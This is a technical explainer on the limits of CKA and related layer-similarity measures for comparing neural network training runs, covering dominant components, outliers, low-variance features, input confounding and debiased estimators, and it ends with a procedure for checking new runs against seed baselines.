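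An invented example shows how far this can lower CKA. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comparison inputs dominate a layer in network A, and a different 100 dominate the corresponding layer in network B. Suppose also that each group sits at a single point far from all the other images. After centering, the cosine between the two first components is

$$-\frac{100}{10{,}000 - 100} \approx -0.01,$$

and CKA is about 0.0001. The networks could arrange the other 9,800 images identically without changing this result noticeably.

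Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving out the images with the largest values along the first component. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block structure in all three runs of the 164-layer network that they examined, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. The first component also explained much less of the variance afterwards. This experiment compared layers within each network, so it doesn't show how much more similar the runs would have become to each other. Because the dominant images differ by seed, a comparison of two runs would have to leave out the dominant images of both.

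Other kernels reduce the problem but don't solve it. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but the dominant images also affected RBF CKA and a version based on cosine similarity. Removing those images eliminated the blocks with every kernel.

The dominant images also change during training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 passes through the data, the outline of the block changed little after pass 20, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer. During the first half of training, the layers in the block differed considerably from their final state. Two checkpoints from one healthy run can therefore look as dissimilar as two networks trained from different seeds.

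### A quirk or a sign of excess capacity

Nguyen and colleagues found several ways to train large networks without strong blocks. The most direct one adds a penalty to the loss whenever the first component of a layer explains more than 20% of its variance:

$$\text{penalty} = \alpha \max\left(\frac{\lambda^1}{\|X\|_F^2} - 0.2,\; 0\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda^1$ is the sum of squares along the first component. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy. The table gives some of the results.

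| Training data | Layers | Width | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 | 1× | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 | 1× | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 | 10× | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 | 1× | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 10× | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Shake-Shake regularization, which mixes the outputs of parallel branches in random proportions, also eliminated the blocks. Randomly changing the colours of training images weakened the blocks, as did using 16 images per training step instead of 128, or starting from weights trained on another dataset (transfer learning).

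The penalty, Shake-Shake and transfer learning also made networks trained from different seeds more alike. This is the best evidence that the dominant component causes much of the dissimilarity between large networks. The transfer learning result is weaker evidence because those networks share their pretrained weights.

Good evidence suggests that block structure is a sign of excess capacity. It appears when a network is large for its data, and the accuracy of linear probes improves little from one layer to the next inside a block. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted groups of layers from the middle of networks, accuracy hardly changed in networks with block structure but fell more in those without it. The extra depth had also brought little benefit, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.2% with 56 layers to 94.4% with 164.

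But a network with excess capacity can still be healthy. The 38-layer network with ten times the standard width had block structure and reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% at standard width. Layers in a block also transform their inputs nonlinearly, though the dominant component masks these changes in CKA. The penalty improved accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10 set, and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and the reduced CIFAR-10 set. Nguyen and colleagues caution that even these gains may not come from removing the blocks, since changes to training can have other effects.

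Block structure is therefore a reason to ask whether a smaller network would be enough, but not to discard a run. In the very deep classifier of Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy fell as the number of redundant layers grew.

### Dominant components in language models

Language models can also have layers with one dominant component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component explained 96.66% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 3.89% when the calculation left out the first token of each text. These tokens had much the same effect as the blue or white images. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the first tokens lowered the figure only from 92.41% to 88.16%, so removing one obvious group of inputs does not always remove the dominant component.

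The component can also make extracted features look unstable. In the same work, two sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds had only 4% of their top 50 features in common. Removing the first principal component from the activations raised this to 86%. The autoencoders were small, with 4,096 features and a million training tokens, and the comparison covered only one network. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that a few very large activations may cause some of the disagreement between autoencoders in other experiments.

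A few components can also determine most of a CKA score when no single one dominates. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the similarity between layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat depended largely on the top three principal components. These results compare layers within one model. A dominant component makes two seeds look less alike only if it differs between them, as the background colours did.

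### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a more general result about how a group of inputs can lower CKA. Start with a centered layer $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset $S$ of the inputs where it is and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

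$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}} \cdot \sqrt{d}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average activation vector, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activation vectors. The effective dimension $d$ depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components:

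$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and 25 if 25 components share it equally.

The mechanism is the same as in block structure. Once the two groups are far apart, the gap between them accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, and the copy's first principal component separates the inputs only by group. CKA then measures how well this split matches the arrangement of inputs in the original layer, and the score is low if the two have little in common. The direction of the move doesn't affect the value CKA approaches as the gap grows.

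The group can be as small as one input. Centering makes moving one point away equivalent to moving all the other points the opposite way, so $S$ can contain only the outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier whose original squared length was average, and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1 \times \sqrt{25} \approx 0.0005.$$

The two layers agree exactly about 9,999 of the inputs, and CKA rates them as almost entirely unrelated.

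However, a single point has to move very far to have this effect. Suppose 25 components share the original variance equally and the point moves in a direction the layer doesn't otherwise use. The table gives approximate CKA scores, with distances in multiples of the typical length of an activation vector.

| Distance moved | One input moves | 100 inputs move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
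| 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.20 | Below 0.01 |

A hundred inputs that move together need to move only a tenth as far as a single input to lower the similarity score by the same amount, so groups of images with a shared trait are a more likely source of false alarms than isolated outliers. In an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the small convolutional architecture from the layer-matching test, Davari and colleagues likewise had to move a single image relatively far to get a low score.

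In the same network, they also fitted linear boundaries at the last layer before the output, which separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved that layer's representations of a whole group of images in a direction that did not cross any boundary. CKA quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions of the layer with more than 90% accuracy. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of such a move, its activations stay the same and the rest of the network is unaffected.

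RBF CKA has a similar weakness. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. Nothing changed within either cube, but both linear and RBF CKA soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA was unaffected only with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, but that setting had made it much worse at matching layers.

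Some researchers now try to reduce this sensitivity before calculating CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered text, removes the five dimensions with the highest variance from both activation matrices. This can keep a few extreme dimensions from dominating the score, but it also discards any real difference in those dimensions.

### Changing a CKA map on purpose

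A network's CKA map is a table of the similarity between every pair of its layers. Researchers use these maps to describe how architectures differ, and block structure is a pattern in them. Davari and colleagues asked whether they could change a map without changing what the network does.

They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it for another 30 epochs with two objectives. One kept its outputs close to those of the original network, and the other brought its CKA map closer to a chosen target. The procedure lowered the weight on the map objective when accuracy on held-out images fell too far, and raised it otherwise.

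Davari and colleagues made a network's first and last layers highly similar in one case, and all its layers highly similar in another, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The network's average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images stayed about the same. Davari and colleagues made some similarity maps resemble comical pictures while keeping accuracy similar. They could also lower the similarity between all layers, but they report the slight loss of accuracy only for the two cases that raised it.

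They then applied the method to wide ResNets and gave them CKA maps almost identical to a narrow ResNet's, without substantially changing their performance. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. This supports the view that large networks don't need block structure to perform well.

When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network whose layers they had made more similar, they found that a group of images from one class had moved away from all the others. Their theorem describes this kind of move, but the training objective had specified only the similarity map, not how to produce it.

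These experiments prove that networks with similar accuracy can have very different CKA maps, but not that ordinary training often produces such differences, because no standard recipe rewards a network for its CKA map. Davari and colleagues likewise note that some of the changes they studied are "not necessarily encountered in many applications". They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. Comparing two seeds of a known recipe is safer, though naturally occurring cases of dominant images are then a greater concern than deliberately altered maps.

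### Tasks with several valid solutions

The false alarms above come from a few inputs or components that outweigh the rest of a layer. But two healthy networks can also differ throughout a layer because they solve the task in different ways. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) illustrates this with exclusive or (XOR), a function of two binary inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

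A network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR in at least two ways. One neuron can compute OR and the other AND, and the network outputs OR minus AND. Alternatively, one neuron can detect the input (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and the network outputs their sum.

| Input | XOR | First network: OR, AND | Second network: only first input is 1, only second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
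| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks are correct for every input, but they group the inputs differently. The first network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical activations and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart. The second gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical activations and puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) furthest apart. Their tables of distances are negatively correlated (about −0.79 for straight-line distances). Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.2. Reordering or rotating the neurons cannot remove the difference, because no rotation can separate two inputs that have the same activations.

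The uniqueness theorem of Braun and colleagues for solutions with the smallest weights doesn't apply here, because no linear network can compute XOR.

The two XOR networks are hand-built examples, and the representations of trained networks don't differ this completely. Hermann and Lampinen trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, on lists of 32 binary inputs. Half of each list contained a feature that a single linear layer could detect, and the other half a feature that required XOR. When the easy feature predicted the label perfectly, different runs learned very similar representations. When it didn't help predict the label and the networks had to rely on the XOR feature, the representations were much less similar, though still positively correlated. Measuring similarity with CKA gave much the same pattern as correlating tables of distances.

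Hermann and Lampinen suggest that the correlations stay positive because a wide layer probably contains some neurons of each type. One run may rely more on OR and AND, and another more on the separate combinations, but each run partly represents both solutions. If so, wider layers would reduce this kind of disagreement but not remove it.

They found a similar effect of difficulty in image classifiers. Each network learned to identify the shape, colour or texture of objects in artificial pictures, and texture was the hardest. The average correlation between the distance tables of two networks was 0.624 for shape but only 0.408 for texture. Two untrained networks scored 0.619, so training on texture left networks less alike than they were before training. These averages combine several layers and two architectures, so they can't serve as seed baselines. But they show that a score that would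 be worryingly low for one task can be normal for another, even on the same images.

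## Faulty or different networks that look similar

A faulty run can also score as high as a healthy one. CKA depends mostly on a layer's largest principal components, so it can miss the loss of information in smaller ones. Early layers can score high just because both networks process the same images. And if every run has the same fault, comparing the runs won't reveal it.

### Deleting most of a layer

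Ding and colleagues tested how much of a layer they could remove before they could detect the loss with a similarity measure. They deleted more and more principal components from a layer of a pretrained BERT model, starting with the smallest, and calculated the distance between the original layer and what remained. They counted the loss as detected when this distance exceeded the average distance between seeds. To see how the deletions affected accuracy, they trained linear probes to tell positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones. A probe on BERT's full last layer was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

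The table shows the point at which each measure first detected the loss in the last layer, which has 768 components.

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 345 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

A layer that had lost nearly 97% of its components was still closer to the original by CKA than the average healthy model from another seed. PWCCA did best, but it also missed a drop of almost five percentage points. All three measures would probably miss more than this in practice, because the threshold is an average. Some healthy pairs exceed it, so a researcher who wanted few false alarms would have to set it higher.

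The formulas explain why CKA reacts so late. Let $X_k$ be a copy of layer $X$ that keeps only the $k$ largest components. The components that remain are the same in both, so the formulas for CKA and the normalized squared Procrustes distance simplify to

$$\text{CKA}(X, X_k) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad d^2(X, X_k) = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}},$$

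where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of component $i$. CKA squares the variances, which makes small components count for very little. Suppose one component has 30% of the variance and seventy others have 1% each. Deleting all seventy removes most of the layer's variance, but CKA is still 0.96. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.90 out of a possible 2.

Ding and colleagues repeated the test on each of BERT's last five layers, with 14 levels of deletion in each of ten models. The rank correlation between distance and loss of probe accuracy was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. CKA responds to lost information, but less reliably than the other two.

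Deleting the smallest components first is close to the worst case for CKA, and a real fault is unlikely to damage a layer in that order. The weakness matters more if the small components of trained networks contain important information.

### Important features with little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of an input, each with a separate output. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even for new inputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two features had equivalent roles in the task.

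*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. With only the two largest principal components kept, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. The network did use the hard feature's small share of the variance, since shifting the activations along that feature's direction reversed its outputs for the hard feature. The same shift left its outputs for the easy feature unchanged unless it was extremely large.

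By a rough calculation, CKA would drop very little if a run failed to learn the hard feature. Suppose the easy feature occupies one component with 50% of the variance, the hard feature occupies another with 5%, and 45 other components have 1% each. If a second network's layer is identical except that it lacks the hard feature, CKA between the two layers is 0.995.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. The first is learning order: the network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. The second cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature such as XOR in several ways, and may spread it over several partial codes. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers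 trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the entries relevant to it.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network learned both perfectly. A fault that affects only rare cases could therefore be especially hard to see in a similarity score.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variance, even though it was the hardest of the three to learn. Simpler networks trained with the optimizer Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured hard features. A network's small components therefore don't necessarily contain its hardest features.

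The imbalance can make networks that do different things look alike. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each combination of features and compared their tables of distances between inputs. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

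This is a serious problem for the seed baseline. If healthy runs solve a hard task in different ways, they will not be very similar to one another. A run that had learned only the easy features could then score above the baseline without being able to do the task. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about neuroscience, where researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat that as the best any model could achieve. Researchers count the unpredicted activity as noise, but some of it may be an important computation that the two brains represent in incompatible ways.

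These networks were small and the tasks artificial, and the networks trained on easy features did their own task correctly. In an ordinary project, a run that missed a hard feature would usually be less accurate on the examples that depend on it. The fault is most likely to go unnoticed when those examples are too few to affect the overall accuracy and nobody tests them separately.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

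Networks can also have similar representations when they have learned different things, or when one of them is untrained. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They trained one on the true labels and one on random labels, which it could only memorize, and left the third untrained. Across five seeds, the early layers of the first network had relatively high CKA with those of the other two. Yet the filters in the first two layers looked completely different across the three networks, and linear probes indicated that these layers were not equally useful for classifying images. CKA was high whether or not the networks had started from the same seed.

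Very different filters can produce similar arrangements of the images. Consider an untrained linear layer of $D$ neurons whose weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected similarity between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} (w_i \cdot x)(w_i \cdot x')\right] = x \cdot x'.$$

If the layer is wide, its table of similarities is nearly a copy of the table for the raw inputs. Replacing negative sums with zero changes these similarities, but on average they still depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Two such layers can therefore have unrelated weights and still have a CKA close to 1. A high CKA means that the two layers arrange the images alike, which is not enough to conclude that the networks have learned the same features.

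Early layers can resemble those of a network that has learned nothing. Their similarity is therefore not enough to support the suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that early layers agreed between networks trained on true and shuffled labels because both groups had learned simple features such as edges. However, the resemblance to a network that has learned nothing was measured with CKA, and Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

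Kornblith and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of what Davari and colleagues found. They compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100 and found that the early layers were similar. Similarity to untrained networks was "much lower", and they took this as evidence that training produces the shared representations.

Part of the conflict may come from wording. A CKA of 0.8, for example, would be high on a scale from 0 to 1 but much lower than the 0.95 that two trained networks might reach. The layers matter too, because Davari and colleagues claim high similarity only for early layers, whereas Kornblith and colleagues describe the overall pattern.

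The networks also differed. Davari and colleagues used 7-by-7-pixel filters in the first two layers, with 16 filters in each. Kornblith and colleagues used 3-by-3 filters, starting with 96 per layer. The number of filters is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since more random filters should preserve the arrangement of the inputs more faithfully and so make untrained networks look more similar, not less. Filter size might contribute, but neither study varied it separately.

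An early layer can score well without having trained. If a bug froze the first two layers at their random starting weights, their CKA with a healthy run might still be fairly high. The researcher would have to compare it with the seed baseline for those layers to notice the shortfall.

### Removing the effect of the inputs

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look more closely related than they are. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and made two random networks from it by adding separate random noise to all its weights. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. Using so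 few images may have inflated both scores, but it doesn't explain why the random pair scored higher.

Their correction, deconfounded CKA, subtracts the part of each layer's similarity table that the inputs can explain:

1. Calculate the table of dot products between the raw inputs, $K^0$, and the same kind of table, $K$, for each layer.
2. For each layer, find the multiple of $K^0$ that comes closest to $K$. It is $\alpha = \langle K^0, K\rangle / \langle K^0, K^0\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
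3. Subtract it to get $K - \alpha K^0$.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the result to zero and rescale it, because a true table of dot products has no negative eigenvalues.
5. Calculate CKA from the two corrected tables.

The size of the correction depends on how closely each layer resembles the inputs. Let $c$ be the ordinary CKA between the two layers, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be each layer's CKA with the inputs. Without step 4, the corrected score is

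$$\frac{c - r_1 r_2}{\sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}}.$$

Two layers that each have a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs, and nothing else in common, have a CKA of 0.81 with each other. The correction reduces this to 0. If the CKA between the two layers is 0.9 instead of 0.81, the corrected score is 0.47.

In the example with 20 images, the correction lowered the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now ranked higher, as it should.

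Cui and colleagues then tested whether each measure could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They made the random networks either by adding much stronger noise to the weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks, by block of layers.

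| Block | CKA, noise | Deconfounded CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Deconfounded CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction made a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 but almost none from block 5 onwards. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do differ in their later layers, because the two datasets contain different classes. The method also assumes that the inputs' similarities add linearly to a layer's own, which becomes less plausible with depth. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the inputs' table improved detection in deep blocks, but it discards everything that the earlier layers contributed.

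Networks that differ only in seed are a harder case. Deconfounded CKA matched corresponding layers across five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, as ordinary CKA did, but it was hardly better at finding seeds that behave differently. Among 50 such networks, the rank correlation between distance and the difference in accuracy on damaged images was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and only 0.145 with deconfounded CKA. Deconfounding makes a high score in an early layer more meaningful, but it doesn't solve the problem of small components.

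### Faults shared by every run

In all these cases, a better measure or a stricter baseline could in principle reveal the difference. Neither helps when the fault is in the training setup that all runs share, such as a bug in the code or data, because comparing seeds can detect only what varies between runs.

Suppose a data file swaps the labels "cat" and "dog". Ten networks trained on it would learn the swapped labels, and their layers would be as similar to each other as those of correctly trained networks. Even a comparison with a correctly trained network might not reveal the error, because both kinds of network have to separate cats from dogs. Their hidden layers could be the same, and only the output weights for the two classes would be exchanged. Testing on correctly labelled images would expose the error, but testing on images from the same faulty file would not.

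A leaked label is harder to notice. *ReSi* includes a test that adds artificial shortcut features to the training data, which can reveal the correct label. The shortcut is always right in one group of five networks, random in another, and right for a fixed percentage of examples in others. The test assumes that networks which all learned to rely on the same leak will resemble one another. If a real dataset had such a leak, it would affect every seed, so good agreement between seeds would be expected.

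Networks that have all learned a shortcut from the leak might even agree better than healthy networks. A shortcut is usually easier to learn than the real task, and Hermann and Lampinen found that different runs learned very similar representations when an easy feature predicted the label perfectly.

Comparing a network from the faulty group with one trained on clean data could reveal the leak, but only if the shortcut varies across the comparison inputs. If the shortcut is the same in every input, a layer's response to it does not affect the distances between inputs, and a network that relies on the shortcut might look much like one that ignores it. *ReSi* adds random shortcuts to its test examples before comparing networks, so the shortcut varies from one input to the next.

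Ding and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT, and even the best was right on less than 60% of the sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings. The seed affected each copy's accuracy, but none did well, so the main cause was probably something they shared, such as their training data or pretrained weights. Comparing the copies could help find the worst ones, but it could not show that the best one was also unreliable.

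Networks can also share a poor design choice. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiment on excess depth, networks with 18 layers had an average accuracy of 94.8%, and those with 66 layers had 91.3%. Someone who had trained only the 66-layer version from several seeds would have had no reason to think 91.3% was low.

A shared fault also distorts later checks, because the seed baseline comes from the faulty runs. If someone then fixes the bug and trains a new network, that network may score below the baseline and appear faulty.

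## How to check a new training run

A low similarity score means little until a researcher knows how much healthy runs of the same training recipe differ. The procedure below combines published methods that researchers have tested separately, but apparently no one has tested the full procedure on a collection of known faults.

1. Train several reference runs with the same recipe and different seeds, and confirm from their loss and accuracy that they are healthy.
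2. Fix the comparison inputs and the training step.
3. Record the same layers in every run, with the inputs in the same order.
4. Calculate at least two similarity measures between corresponding layers for every pair of runs.
5. Compare the new run with the seed baseline, layer by layer.
6. If the new run falls outside the baseline, use other tests to find out why.

It is best to choose the inputs, layers, measures and threshold before looking at the new run, because someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find one in which a healthy run looks odd.

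### Reference runs and measures

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains the reason for reference runs. Comparing recipe A's score with recipe B's assumes that a second run of recipe A would score the same. Rerunning recipe A with new seeds tests this assumption, and any claimed difference between recipes has to exceed the resulting spread. In that study of fine-tuned language models, the variance between seeds was about twice the variance from having a limited number of test questions.

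Reference runs can vary the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much each affects the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs per case. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either source alone produced almost as much spread as both together. However, five runs give only a rough estimate, and layer similarity may behave differently from loss. The simplest rule is to vary in the reference runs whatever varies in the new run.

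Loss and accuracy should determine which runs count as references. Excluding a run because its layers look unusual would make the baseline too narrow. Faulty runs should still be left out because they would make the baseline too wide. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that standard outlier tests become conservative when the reference set contains outliers, so they miss more outliers. The check would also miss a fault shared by every reference run.

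One measure is not enough because each has a known weakness. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, CKA was not sensitive enough to lost components and PWCCA was too sensitive to the seed, with Procrustes distance in between. CKA and Procrustes distance therefore make a reasonable pair. Another option is mutual nearest neighbours, the average fraction of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two layers share. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, used a form of CKA as its main measure and mutual nearest neighbours only to confirm the results. Choosing a main measure in advance also avoids giving a healthy run two chances to fail.

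### Why too few inputs inflate the score

Two unrelated neurons rarely have a correlation of exactly zero over a limited set of inputs. Over $N$ inputs, the square of their correlation averages about $1/(N-1)$. The numerator of CKA adds up one squared term for every pair of neurons, and because squares are never negative, these chance correlations accumulate instead of cancelling. For independent neurons with a variance of 1,

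$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = (N-1)\, D_X D_Y.$$

After normalization, the CKA of two unrelated layers is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_X}{D_X + N + 1} \cdot \frac{D_Y}{D_Y + N + 1}},$$

a formula that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) cite in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. When there are many more inputs than neurons, and the layers are equally wide, this is roughly the width divided by the number of inputs. The table gives the chance level for two layers of the same width.

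| Neurons per layer | 256 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 512 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The table overstates the problem for real networks because the neurons in a trained layer are correlated. Accounting for this in the same calculation replaces the layer's width with its effective dimension. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons, each with an effective dimension of 25, would score only about 0.02 on 1,000 inputs.

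The inflation affects the reference runs and the new run alike, so it doesn't by itself make a healthy run look faulty. But it can hide a fault. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić consider two layers that share part of their signal and are otherwise independent. If $c$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the expected score for layers of width $D$ is roughly

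$$\frac{Nc + D}{N + D}.$$

Suppose pairs of healthy runs have a true CKA of 0.9, and a faulty run has a true CKA of 0.5 with each healthy one. With 4,096 independent neurons and 256 inputs, the measured scores would be 0.994 and 0.971. With 10,000 inputs they would be 0.93 and 0.65, making the faulty run much easier to notice.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance level of $k/(N-1)$, regardless of width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

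### Unbiased and minibatch CKA

Most of the inflation in CKA comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices. Each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, which is positive in every layer. Multiplying the two diagonals together therefore adds a positive amount even if the layers have nothing in common. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA, sets the diagonals to zero:

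$$\text{HSIC}_1(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left( \operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1}\; \mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\, \mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1} \right).$$

Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the similarity matrices of the two layers with their diagonals set to zero, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $n$ is the number of inputs. The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two center the matrices. Using this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated layers.

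Murphy and colleagues showed the difference between ordinary and debiased CKA with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. They compared the recordings with the layers of image classifiers, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA barely changed for one type of recording and didn't change at all for another. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly matched recordings, it was slightly positive for the first type only. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that adding random noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA.

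The unbiased estimator also makes it possible to calculate CKA in small batches. For 10,000 inputs, each full similarity matrix has 100 million entries, and the activations of a wide convolutional layer take up even more memory. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the inputs into $k$ batches and averaged the HSIC values before dividing:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(K_i, L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(K_i, K_i)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(L_i, L_i)}}.$$

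$K_i$ and $L_i$ are the two layers' similarity matrices for batch $i$. "Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" uses batches of 256 and goes through the test set ten times, with new random batches each time. It proves that the average HSIC approaches the value for the whole dataset as the number of passes grows. The ordinary estimator would not work here because each batch would have the chance level of 256 inputs, and averaging more batches would not lower it.

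*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the denominator of debiased CKA is still biased if a researcher records only some of a layer's neurons. Neuroscientists can seldom record them all, but someone comparing artificial networks can usually avoid the problem by recording the whole layer.

### What shuffling the inputs can test

Not every measure has an unbiased version. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any measure and estimates the chance level from the data:

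1. Calculate the similarity $s$ of the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Put all $K + 1$ scores in order and take the threshold $\tau$ near the top. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
4. Rescale the original score to

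$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the original score is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.50. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. The p-value is the number of scores at least as high as the original, counting the original itself, divided by $K + 1$.

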